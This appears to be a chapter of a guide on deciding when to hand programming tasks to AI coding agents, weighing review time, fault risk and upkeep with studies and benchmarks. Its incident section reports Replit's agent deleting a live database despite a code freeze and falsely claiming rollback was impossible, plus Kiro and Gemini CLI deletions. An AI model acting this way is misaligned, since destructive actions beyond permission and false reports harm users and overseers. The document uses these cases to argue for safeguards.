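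*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes another young codebase, which a company imported in July 2026 after building its first version with an AI agent. It had about 406,000 lines and a good set of tests. But many of the first version's faults appeared only under real load and with real data, so even an agent that could read every line of the code would have lacked the information to find them.

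### Signs that a task depends on the system

Since age is an unreliable guide, the programmer can roughly judge how much a task depends on the surrounding system by comparing how long it would take her with how long it would take a capable newcomer. If the times are close, the task is nearly self-contained. In the earlier example of two hours against eight, the newcomer spends six hours learning things the programmer already knows. The agent has to find those things in the code, get them from her or do without them.

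She can also look for more specific signs:

- **Separate decisions in several files.** The number of files matters less than the number of different decisions. The .NET agent's removal of old settings from 112 files was largely one decision repeated. A change to four files is harder if each belongs to a different part of the system and all four have to agree.
- **Effects on other teams.** If another team's code reads the result, or another department uses it, she may not know everything that has to stay the same. The invoice fix affects the tax accountant, who never looks at the code. At Itaú, most features involved agreements between more than one service.
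- **Rules nobody wrote down.** She can imagine explaining the task to the newcomer and note each sentence that starts with "oh, and". Anything on that list that isn't in the codebase is unwritten knowledge.
- **Behaviour that depends on real data or real use.** If a fault appears only with live customer records, on one operating system or under heavy traffic, reading the code won't be enough.

Asking the agent for a plan before it changes anything is a quick way to find out more. The plan should list the files it would change, the other code that uses them, and what it assumes about each. If the plan for the invoice fix lists only invoices as using the shared date function, she knows the agent has missed the tax file. Correcting the plan takes a minute, while finding the same mistake in finished code could take much longer. A plan that looks right is only weak reassurance, because she can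 spot a missing fact only if she remembers it herself.

This is also a reason to be careful in unfamiliar code. Suppose the newcomer delegates the eight-hour task. Specifying, checking and repairing the work might take four and a half hours, which would appear to save three and a half. But the newcomer can't recognise a broken rule that no one has mentioned. If AI help adds a one-in-ten chance of missing a fault that takes 40 hours to fix, the expected loss is four hours, more than the time saved. A half-hour conversation with someone who knows the system may help more than any amount of extra reading.

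### Writing the rules down

Many teams now keep an instruction file like the .NET team's, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Experiments suggest these files do little to help an agent pass tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 smaller Python projects. Files written by the projects' own developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be due to chance. AI-written files lowered it slightly, which could also be chance. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no detectable gain in correctness in three Python projects, although its data could not rule out a benefit of up to 10 or 15 percentage points.

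Both results are about general files and automatic tests, which limits what they can show about unwritten knowledge. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, an AI that had seen the original solution first rewrote each task as a detailed specification, which probably supplied much of the information a programmer would otherwise have had to remember. The tests also couldn't measure whether an agent followed the project's conventions, and breaking them is one reason maintainers reject code that passes.

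The agents did follow the instructions. They ran more tests and explored more of the code, which raised computing costs by more than 20% on average. The increase was small in dollars. For Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, the developers' file raised the cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30. Saving a programmer even one minute of review would cover the extra 15 cents.

Evidence on quality is more encouraging but less certain. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, used difference-in-differences to study open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, a standard score for how hard code is to follow rose by 53% in repositories without instructions or other settings for AI, and by 27% in repositories with them. Commits increased in both groups.

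This apparent halving of the damage may not be real. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, which happens fairly often by chance. Projects with instructions were also more popular, and their teams may have been more careful in other ways. Some teams may have written the files only after they started using agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

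Together, the studies suggest that a short file works better than a general description of the project. Gloaguen and colleagues found that overviews of a repository didn't help, and they recommend including only requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. For the shop, a useful line would be "The monthly tax file has its own date format, and changes to invoices must not affect it." The file doesn't need to mention that the shop's code is in Python, because an agent can find that out for itself.

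The file also needs upkeep. In a separate sample of company repositories, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams had never modified 74% of their AI instructions and settings after adding them. Since agents tend to follow the file, an outdated rule can be worse than none. If the accountant switches to a new format in January, somebody has to update that line.

Some knowledge belongs in the description of a single task instead. The Itaú engineer's template had a section for forbidden actions, which listed folders the agent must not touch and changes it had to refer to a person. In the database case, the team kept a folder of past decisions, lessons and ruled-out explanations so that the agent would not start a new session and spend an hour on an idea that had failed the week before.

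### Separating the parts

A module is a part of a codebase that other parts use only through a defined set of functions. If its boundary is clear, an agent can change the code inside without knowing much about the rest. If the shop's invoices and tax file both call the same date function, changing it for German customers could alter both. If each has its own date function, the programmer can give the agent the invoice module alone and check that nothing outside it has changed.

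The Stanford group has some evidence that modularity helps. AI Engineer's *How to Quantify AI ROI in Software Engineering* (2025) describes an experimental index of tests, type declarations (labels for the kind of data each piece of code accepts), documentation, modularity and code quality. Differences in the index accounted for about 40% of the variation in how much teams gained from AI. But modularity is only one of the five components, so the result doesn't show how much it contributes. Teams that keep their code tidy may also be better at using AI for other reasons.

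At Itaú, the engineer divided the work along similar lines. An agent worked alone on standard parts such as message queues and connections to other services, while the engineer supervised the code containing the bank's business rules. The right boundary only became clear over time, from where the agents' work kept needing correction. Any team can keep a record of such corrections.

Reorganising code just to suit an agent takes time too. If separating the date functions takes six hours and saves half an hour on each later task, the programmer recovers that time after twelve tasks. If that part of the system changes only twice a year, this takes six years, and the programmer would do better to write two extra sentences in each request.

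### Giving the agent working access

An agent that can't build and run the software can't check whether its change works, so the programmer has to. In the .NET runtime project, the share of the agent's changes that were merged rose sharply after the team opened the firewall and wrote build instructions, though other things changed as well. One of the agent's failed changes there involved a Windows function that it couldn't test on Windows.

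An agent's access to the surrounding system can matter more than its reasoning ability. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* concludes that agents got stuck more from lack of access than from poor reasoning. This finding comes from one company, but it fits how people debug databases. A person trying to find out why a query is slow would look at the live database, while an agent that sees only the code has to reason about data it has never seen.

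Before delegating a task of this kind, she can have the agent build the project, run one existing test and reproduce the fault. If it can't, she should fix that first or do the task herself. The agent may also need access to several repositories at once. At Itaú, the agent that drafted specifications could read all nine of the project's repositories.

For faults that depend on real data, a recent copy of the database with customers' personal details removed is often enough. The agent can run any query on it, and a mistake damages only the copy.

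## Judging the cost of an undetected error

However well the programmer specifies and checks a task, she will miss some faults. In the earlier payments example, the expected loss from these faults (qL, the added chance of a fault times the hours lost to it) was enough to turn a gain into a net loss. The labels people usually use to judge this loss, "low-stakes" and "high-stakes", cover four things that don't always go together.

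### The four parts of the loss

They are the size of the loss for each person affected, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it reaches, and how soon it shows. Four faults at the shop illustrate how differently they can combine:

| Fault | Loss per person | Reversible? | Reach | Shows after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crooked banner on the home page | Almost none | Yes, in minutes | Every visitor | Minutes |
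| Swapped dates in the tax file | Days of corrections | Yes, with effort | One accountant | Up to a year |
| Some customers pay twice | One refund | Mostly | 20 people a day | Weeks |
| Customers' addresses open to the public | Unknown, possibly serious | No | Every customer | Perhaps never |

The error in the banner reaches as many people as any other error here, but it matters least. The error in the tax file affects one person, but by the time anyone notices it, the accountant may have a year of wrong entries to correct.

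For a fault that people can put right, the parts combine roughly like this:

L = F + n × d × c

F is the time needed to find and correct the fault, n is the number of people it affects each day, d is the number of days before anyone notices, and c is the time needed to put things right for each person. Suppose the payments change double-charges 20 customers a day, and nobody notices for 39 days, until a customer checks a card statement and complains. Each refund and apology takes half an hour, and finding and correcting the fault takes ten hours. L is then 10 + 20 × 39 × 0.5 = 400 hours, the figure in the earlier example.

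Now suppose she wants a throwaway script to rename copies of 200 product photos. If it misnames some, she will notice when she uploads them, and rerunning it will take half an hour. With a q of 1%, the expected loss is 18 seconds for the script and 4 hours for the payments change. Over 200 tasks of each kind, the expected losses are 1 hour for the scripts and 800 hours for the payments changes. If the agent saves her an hour on each script, she still saves time overall even if every script is wrong.

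Multiplying q by L works for losses the shop can absorb many times over. It is a poor guide to a loss that would close the shop, because there would be no later tasks to average it over. The harm from the exposed addresses shouldn't be measured in hours, because no amount of work makes them private again. For both kinds of loss, she should first look for a way to make the worst case smaller, and do the task herself if there is none.

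### A deleted database at Replit

Replit's AI agent builds and runs applications from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying it out when it deleted his application's live database, even though he had declared a code freeze, which meant that nothing was to change. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's admission that it had violated explicit instructions. An agent's explanation of its conduct is weak evidence, but NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

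The freeze was only an instruction. The agent had access to the production database while doing development work, so nothing stopped it when it failed to follow the instruction.

The loss was temporary. The agent reported that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible and that every version of the database was gone. According to his posts in LatestLY, Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, the loss would have been permanent. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, improved its rollback system and began work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Vanlightly recounts that a few days later another agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of a user who was just experimenting with it.

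### Two disputed cases at Amazon

In December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending went down in one of its 39 regions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times's account, which cites Amazon employees. In that account, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes by itself. It deleted and recreated the system, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Kiro had an operator's permissions, and nobody else had to review its changes.

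Amazon blames user error, namely a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it denies the newspaper's report of a second outage. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

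The two sides disagree about whether AI caused the outage, which matters for q, but they largely agree that overly broad permissions made it possible. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one of them, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. More than 22,000 people reported problems to an outage tracker, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026). An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting that discussed it.

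Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to the company, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company updated its internal guidance.

Even by Amazon's account, the case is a useful warning. The AI changed nothing itself, so limiting its permissions would have made no difference. The missing safeguards were an up-to-date wiki and a system that kept one engineer's error from spreading.

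Amazon also denies reports that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. But NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" that requires engineers to document changes and get two reviews before deploying them. The reset covers about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Both could be true, because the reported rules apply to changes to those systems whether or not engineers used AI.

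### How much AI raises the fault rate

These incidents are informative about L but poor evidence about q, because journalists don't report agent sessions that end without trouble. Surveys cover ordinary work better. The broadest is by DORA, a Google Cloud research group that has studied software delivery for more than a decade.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025, found that people who had adopted AI more fully reported more instability than people with similar traits and working environments who had adopted it less, along with faster delivery and better code. The report measures instability by change fail rate and rework rate. The change fail rate is the share of deployments (releases of new code into use) that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. The rework rate is the share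 of deployments that are unplanned and happen because of an incident.

The previous year's survey also linked AI adoption to instability, with an estimated rise of 7.2% for every 25% increase in adoption. It linked AI to slightly slower delivery too, but that result has since reversed. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve before stability. DORA found no sign that AI adoption reduced the harm instability does to products or staff, though some teams hope that fixing failures quickly will make up for having more of them.

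A programmer can't take q directly from these results, because DORA reports the 2025 effect in standard deviations and the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the difference. DORA's measure of AI adoption also includes how much people trust AI output. People who trust it more may check it less, so part of the effect may come from skipped checks.

Deployments can become less stable even if AI-assisted changes are no worse than others. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a deployment containing five changes fails 4.9% of the time, and one containing ten fails 9.6% of the time. AI does increase the number of changes. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports a 98% rise in merged pull requests, based on records from companies that use AI assistants, though Faros sells software for analysing such records. A team that merges twice as many changes but deploys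 on the same schedule would look less stable to DORA even if q were zero. It could avoid this by deploying in smaller batches.

The .NET maintainers reverted the agent's merged changes about as rarely as those written by people, which is evidence that q can be close to zero when people review carefully. This is consistent with DORA's survey, because the maintainers read the agent's work closely and chose its tasks, while the survey's respondents include teams with weak tests and hurried reviews. Google Cloud similarly attributes the survey result to a larger volume of changes, which leads to instability where testing, version control and feedback are poor. Newer tools may not have solved the problem. By the second quarter of 2026, when AI was writing more than half of merged code, DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) still listed failure rates as a concern.

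Reverts and failed deployments are poor measures of security flaws. Code that lets a stranger read customers' orders needs no urgent fix until someone finds the flaw, so it counts as a success in both records. A count of flaws in AI-written code doesn't measure q either, because people also write insecure code and reviewers catch some of the flaws. Without a better figure for q, the programmer has to rely on L, and the loss from a security flaw is often irreversible, widespread and slow to appear.

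### What one percentage point can cost

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) includes a calculator for the cost of failures. It multiplies the number of deployments a year by the share that fail, the hours each failure takes to fix and the cost of an hour's downtime. In its sample case, a company goes from 50 deployments a year to 56 after adopting AI, and the failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure takes four hours to fix, at $100,000 an hour, so the yearly cost rises from $1 million to $1.344 million.

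About $120,000 of the $344,000 increase would have come from the additional deployments even if the failure rate had stayed at 5%. The other $224,000 comes from the extra percentage point in the failure rate, and amounts to $4,000 per deployment. At the salary DORA assumes, that is roughly 45 hours of a developer's time. AI help with a small change to such a system would rarely save that much.

All of these inputs are assumptions. For the sample company as a whole, the added downtime costs little compared with the $11 million worth of time that DORA assumes AI frees among 500 technical staff. But that total doesn't show which tasks to hand over. The company would gain even more by using AI freely where downtime is cheap and carefully where an hour of it costs $100,000.

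DORA also infers that developers lose less time to instability than they gain from AI, because the survey found that AI had a larger effect on personal effectiveness than on instability. This doesn't follow, because each effect is in standard deviations of its own measure, not in hours.

### Controls that reduce the loss

Reading the payments change more carefully lowers q, the chance that an error goes undetected. Other controls reduce L, the loss from an undetected error, without changing q. Reducing L is often easier because these controls don't depend on anyone spotting the fault in the code.

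Noticing the fault sooner helps most in the payments example. Suppose a program compares each day's card charges with the day's orders and alerts the programmer to any mismatch. It finds the double charges after one day instead of 39, so L falls from 400 hours to 10 + 20 × 1 × 0.5 = 20. The expected loss falls from 4 hours to 0.2, so handing over the change gains her 0.95 hours instead of losing 2.85, even though the agent is no more reliable than before.

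A staged release reduces the number of people affected by an error. The shop might give the new version to 5% of customers, wait, and then extend it to everyone. If the new checkout page doesn't load, 95% of customers never see the problem. Staging is much less useful for faults that take a long time to show. With one double charge a day and customers who read their statements monthly, the shop would see no problem in the first few days and would release the fault to everyone. She should base the waiting time on how long the fault takes to show, or add the daily comparison.

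Limiting an agent's permissions makes some losses impossible. An agent that can only read the live database can't delete it, no matter what it misunderstands. The Replit case shows why a written prohibition can't replace these limits. Requiring approval before each action is better than a prohibition, but it relies on a person reading the fortieth request as carefully as the first. The agent's account also needs its own permissions, because an agent with the programmer's permissions can do everything she can, including things she would never think of doing.

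An agent working on a test copy can have wide permissions without doing lasting harm. It can try a deletion on a copy of the customer database, and the user can check which accounts disappeared before anyone runs it on the real one. The copy has to be separate, with its own password, so that the agent can't reach the real database. Replit's agent was supposed to be doing development work when it deleted a live database.

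Backups make a loss reversible, within limits. If the shop backs up its database every night, a deletion at five in the afternoon still loses that day's orders. Backups also don't help with leaked addresses or money already sent. The agent's account must not be able to delete the backups, and someone should occasionally restore one to a spare machine to check that it works and how long it takes, rather than rely on the agent's opinion.

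These controls take time to set up, but they also protect against people's mistakes. Amazon argued that a person could have caused the December outage by hand, which is a good reason to have the controls with or without AI. They also become more valuable as the number of changes grows. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to the increase by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks. Even if the share of changes that cause faults stayed the same, twice as many changes would mean twice as many faults to recover from.

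### A graded approval rule

A team can't work out qL for every small edit. A rule that grades changes by the harm they could do gets most of the benefit with much less effort. One version for the shop would be:

| Grade | When it applies | What has to happen first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fault affects only the person who asked, who can simply start again | A glance at the result | Renaming copies of product photos |
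| 2 | Others may see the fault, but it shows at once and takes minutes to undo | Tests pass, and the programmer reads the change | Correcting a help page |
| 3 | A fault could reach customers or another department, or take days to show | A colleague also approves, and the team compares old and new output | German dates on invoices |
| 4 | The change involves money, personal data or logins, or deletes live data | Two colleagues approve, the team rehearses on a copy and tests the way back, and a person carries out the release | The payments change, or deleting idle accounts |

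The worst of the four parts determines the grade. Deleting idle accounts is a tiny change, but it belongs in grade 4 because a mistake is hard to reverse.

The grade should also reflect what the agent can reach while it works. Correcting a help page is normally grade 2, but if the agent has a password that lets it delete the live database, the task is grade 4 because the worst possible result is a deleted database. Taking the password away returns the task to grade 2, and usually takes less time than finding two reviewers.

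Review requirements can also depend on who wrote the change. Rogelberg cites a report, which Amazon denies, that the company would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Such a rule assigns experienced reviewers to the people most likely to miss a fault. But it would treat an AI-written help page as riskier than a handwritten payments change, and a rule for AI-written code alone would not have covered the engineer who followed the outdated wiki. Grading changes by the system they affect, as in Amazon's reported reset, avoids both problems.

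Approval takes time too, so the grades need adjusting as the controls improve. Suppose a second reviewer spends half an hour on the payments change and catches half of the faults that would otherwise get through. On the earlier figures, that is one fault caught per hundred changes. When L is 400 hours, the review saves 4 hours on average. Once the daily comparison has cut L to 20 hours, the review saves only 12 minutes but still takes 30. The shop could then drop the second reviewer for changes whose faults the comparison would catch, and keep both reviewers for a change that might expose card numbers.

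## Judging who will maintain the result

The last term of the formula, M, is the extra upkeep that code written with AI needs compared with handwritten code. The programmer can't observe M when she accepts a change, because the upkeep is spread over years and often falls to somebody else.

### What upkeep involves

Even faultless code needs changes. A tax rate goes up, the company that handles card payments stops supporting its old connection, or the shop's owner decides to sell in Switzerland. Each time, somebody has to find the relevant code, understand it, change it and check that everything around it still works. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-standing estimate that maintenance makes up 60–80% of software's lifetime cost.

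For a single piece of code, M is roughly the number of later changes multiplied by the extra time each one takes. Suppose the shop wants to sell gift vouchers, and handing the work to an agent saves 12 hours before upkeep. The team expects to change the voucher code ten times a year for four years, or 40 times in all. If each change takes 18 minutes longer than it would have with handwritten code, the saving is gone.

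### How working code can make the next change harder

Tests compare outputs, so they can't detect code that works but is hard to change. Duplication is the simplest case. An agent adding vouchers might copy the shop's date-formatting code instead of calling the existing function. Both copies print 04.03 today, but a colleague who later changes the format may find only one of them.

Needless code has a similar effect. If the agent adds a setting nobody asked for, every later reader has to work out whether something depends on it.

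Structural problems in code take longer to show up. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches source code. The first request covers only Python files, and later ones add five more languages. A version that assumes Python throughout can pass every test for the first request, but the second then requires a large rewrite.

Finally, even if the code is clear enough, there may be no one who understands it. When a customer asks why a voucher bought on 29 February expired a day early, someone has to work out the expiry rule from the code.

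### An experiment with a second developer

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of M with human maintainers, a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a filter for total preparation time to a recipe website written in Java, which had about 2,000 lines of deliberately mediocre code and a planted bug. In the second phase, other participants were randomly assigned a finished version made with or without AI, and added a filter for cost per serving without using AI themselves.

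In the first phase, the median AI user took 30.7% less time, but participants used AI only if they already preferred working with it, which weakens this evidence. In the second phase, people who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others. Times varied so much that chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time (p = 0.56). Code quality hardly differed. CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls with each known kind of awkward code, averaged 8.49 for those who inherited AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the others. The company that sells CodeHealth employs the lead researcher.

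Some details suggest that M can even be negative. The feature required changing one convoluted function, and 72% of AI users simplified it, compared with 46% of those who worked without AI. AI users also added tests more often. But people who inherited AI-assisted code more often ended up with long compound conditions (18% against 3%). Borg and colleagues compared many such patterns, so a few differences of this size could be due to chance.

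The experiment is good evidence that AI assistance does not routinely produce code that a stranger can't follow, because the second group would have struggled with such code. But it could not have detected a small slowdown, even an extra 18 minutes per change, which would be enough to cancel the saving on the vouchers. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people for the second phase and got 75, and many of their times were estimates made afterwards. The 95% intervals for the two medians run from about 105 to 180 minutes and from 118 to 210.

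A single extension also can't show problems that build up over repeated changes. A developer can read most of a 2,000-line program in an afternoon and may never notice a duplicated function that would cause trouble at the fifth change. The most prolific AI user added 10,788 lines, five times the size of the original site, yet had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase. The score is an average over files, so it doesn't fall just because there is more code to maintain.

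The second developer was also new to the code in both groups. The experiment therefore compares how readable the code was, and can't measure what a team loses when the original programmer no longer knows her own code. The tools dated from late 2024 and were mostly autocomplete and chat, and the instructions asked for readable, maintainable code.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period. It used difference-in-differences to compare 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The study identified adopters by a Cursor settings file in the project's repository.

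In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain had disappeared after two months, but the decline in quality lasted. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%. Duplication did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

Much of this came from having more code. Once He and colleagues accounted for project size and activity, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. This makes the study easier to reconcile with the recipe experiment, because AI-written code may be only slightly harder to follow, line for line, while a project ends up with far more of it to maintain.

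In the study by He and colleagues, complexity slowed later work, but by their estimate it would take a roughly threefold increase to cancel Cursor's effect, far more than the 42% rise. They think the speed gain faded because many developers used Cursor less once the novelty wore off. Output stayed higher in months when people were still editing their Cursor settings.

The settings file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not how much anyone used it. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, and volunteers may review less strictly than a company would. The tools have also changed since then, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found a comparable rise in complexity in their later study of agent adoption, so the problem persisted with the first agents.

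### Agents that extend their own code

In 2026 several groups built benchmarks in which an agent's earlier decisions affect its later work. SlopCodeBench contains 36 problems divided into 196 steps. The agent writes a small program from scratch, then receives one new requirement after another. It starts each step with no memory of the previous ones and has to build on its existing code. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the structure itself.

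To measure broken structure, Orlanski and colleagues first give each function a weight:

weight = C × √n

C is the number of separate paths through the function, which grows with every "if", and n is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions where C is above 10. In a program with ten functions, each with 5 paths and 25 lines, every function weighs 25 and erosion is zero. If an agent keeps adding special cases to one of them until it has 30 paths and 100 lines, that function weighs 300 and the other nine together weigh 225, so erosion rises to 57%.

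Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which a programmer would normally replace with one shared function.

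The share of steps where the agent met at least the central requirements fell from 65% at the start to 36% at the end. No agent solved a whole problem. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed every test on 14.8% of the steps. This measure is harsh, because one early mistake can make every later step fail too.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs. It rose over time in 53% of the projects, so people's code decays too, but less often than the agents' code. The comparison is loose because the agents' programs were newer and smaller.

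With instructions to avoid common kinds of clutter, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model passed only 9.2% of the steps. Across models, such instructions lowered the starting level of erosion but generally did little to slow its rise.

SWE-CI uses existing projects instead. Each of its 100 tasks covers an average of 233 days of a project's real history. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent compares the code with the version the developers eventually reached and writes a short list of requirements, and a second agent carries them out. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so on more than half. Breakages became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is too close to half to show a general trend.

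Chen and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 models beat the human code on naming and formatting, but all 20 scored lower on an index of maintainability. A reviewer who judges the agents' code by how neat it looks will therefore overestimate how maintainable it is.

### Results for the latest models

The models in those two benchmarks date from spring 2026 or earlier. Two benchmarks from the autumn include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but not the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

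*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 73 features to build in two to ten stages. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages, with 49.3% of its finished features working as a whole. After a failed stage, agents went on without ever noticing the error about 95% of the time.

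In the largest test, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) of Amazon drew 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents saw one request at a time and never learned whether their work had passed the hidden tests. They completed 95% of stand-alone requests, but 51% of chains ended with everything working. Opus 5.5 reached 66.7% and GPT-6 Astra 53.2%. In 23–43% of attempts, depending on the model, work on a later request broke something that had worked before.

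Much of the drop comes from small failure rates compounding. If each of 20 requests has a 95% chance of success, all 20 succeed 36% of the time, close to the 39% of chains that Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed without a slip. Memory doesn't seem to be the main problem, because agents missed their own earlier mistakes both in FeatureArc, where they kept one conversation going throughout, and in Cuadron and Gupta's study, where they started a new one for each request.

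### Untidy code or missed faults

An agent may fail at the tenth request because its earlier code is badly built or because that code has a bug. The difference matters for M, since the first problem requires better code and the second requires better checks. Researchers can separate the two by giving an agent the same new task twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from an agent's.

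*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 sequences of three tasks. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks on their own code, but the disadvantage disappeared when that code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the new task. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found less reassuring results with older models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

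| Study | Earlier agent code passed its tests | Earlier agent code had a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta | About 1 point worse than on human code | Next request failed about twice as often |
| Pan and colleagues | No measurable disadvantage | 7.6 points worse than on human code |
| Wang and colleagues | Agents met 70.2% of the next requirements | Agents met 22.6% |
| Patel and colleagues | Up to 13.1 points worse than on human code | Not tested |

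Part of the gap between the columns arises because hard tasks tend to follow hard tasks. Cuadron and Gupta checked this by giving agents the same requests on the developers' code, and a gap of 9 to 19 points remained.

Patel and colleagues' explanation of their result makes it less of a contradiction than it appears. Small differences in how agent-written code handled invalid input and errors were the best predictors of which code would cause trouble, while the usual measures of complexity did not predict it. The first set of tests had missed these differences in behaviour, so even here some of the damage may have come from hidden faults.

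When agents maintain the code, therefore, a missed fault does more harm than an ugly function. None of these four studies measured how long a person would need to understand the code, and a human maintainer reading a 240-line function may rank the two problems differently.

### Code that nobody has learned

In the earlier example, the programmer could make a change in two hours that would take a capable newcomer eight, largely because she had written much of the code. If she delegates the next hundred changes, she will gradually lose that advantage. Any job the agent can't do will take her longer by hand (H). She will also take longer to check the agent's work (V) and will miss more of its faults (q).

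One of Borg and colleagues' participants, who had let Cursor do most of the work, "felt more like a product manager than a programmer". Working that way may be pleasant, but someone in a product manager's position usually can't repair the code.

The best evidence on this loss is a randomised trial that Shen and Tamkin carried out for Anthropic in January 2026, summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Fifty-two software developers did a learning task with or without AI, then took a test without it. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower on the test (p = 0.01) and had not finished the task significantly faster. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

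*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with logic puzzles. People with cheap access to AI help improved less than people with none, but the difference was small enough that it could easily be chance.

Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that reading and approving an agent's code is a poor way to learn it. But the trial is about learning something new, which is only part of what a maintainer does. It doesn't show how quickly an expert forgets a system she already knows, or whether she could catch up with an hour's reading when she needed to. A team can deliberately make up for some of the lost understanding. Before she merges the voucher code, the programmer could spend fifteen minutes explaining to a colleague, without the agent's help, how a voucher expires and what happens when a customer returns something bought with one. If she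 can't explain part of it, she has found what to study or rewrite, which is easier to do then than during an outage.

### If agents do the maintenance

Most of these worries are less serious if agents make all the later changes. It then hardly matters whether people find the code pleasant to read, and an agent can search for every copy of a duplicated function in seconds. In SlopCodeBench, the average step cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start, but GPT-5.5's steps averaged only $1.51. Even three times that would be less than a programmer earns in a few minutes. Models are also improving. In SWE-CI, each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones.

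For M to stay near zero on this argument, several things would have to be true.

Something has to catch the agent's mistakes before it builds on them. Without a check, an agent must get each change right 99.5% of the time to have a 90% chance of making 20 changes without a mistake, and 99.9% of the time for 100 changes. Review by another agent isn't yet a good enough check. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to review finished code, seven accepted at least 77% of the wrong versions, and the other three rejected at least 41% of the correct ones.

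Outside feedback helps the agent. When Cuadron and Gupta told it after each failed request only that verification had failed, and let it try once more, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. For the two models they studied most closely, naming the failing test once helped about as much as saying three times that verification had failed. A programmer can provide this kind of feedback herself by trying each new feature before she asks for the next.

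The tests also have to cover the old behaviour, and someone has to keep them up to date. The hidden tests in these benchmarks came mostly from the projects' own developers. A team that has only tests written by the agent has a weaker safeguard.

Someone has to write down the reasons behind the code before the only person who knows them leaves.

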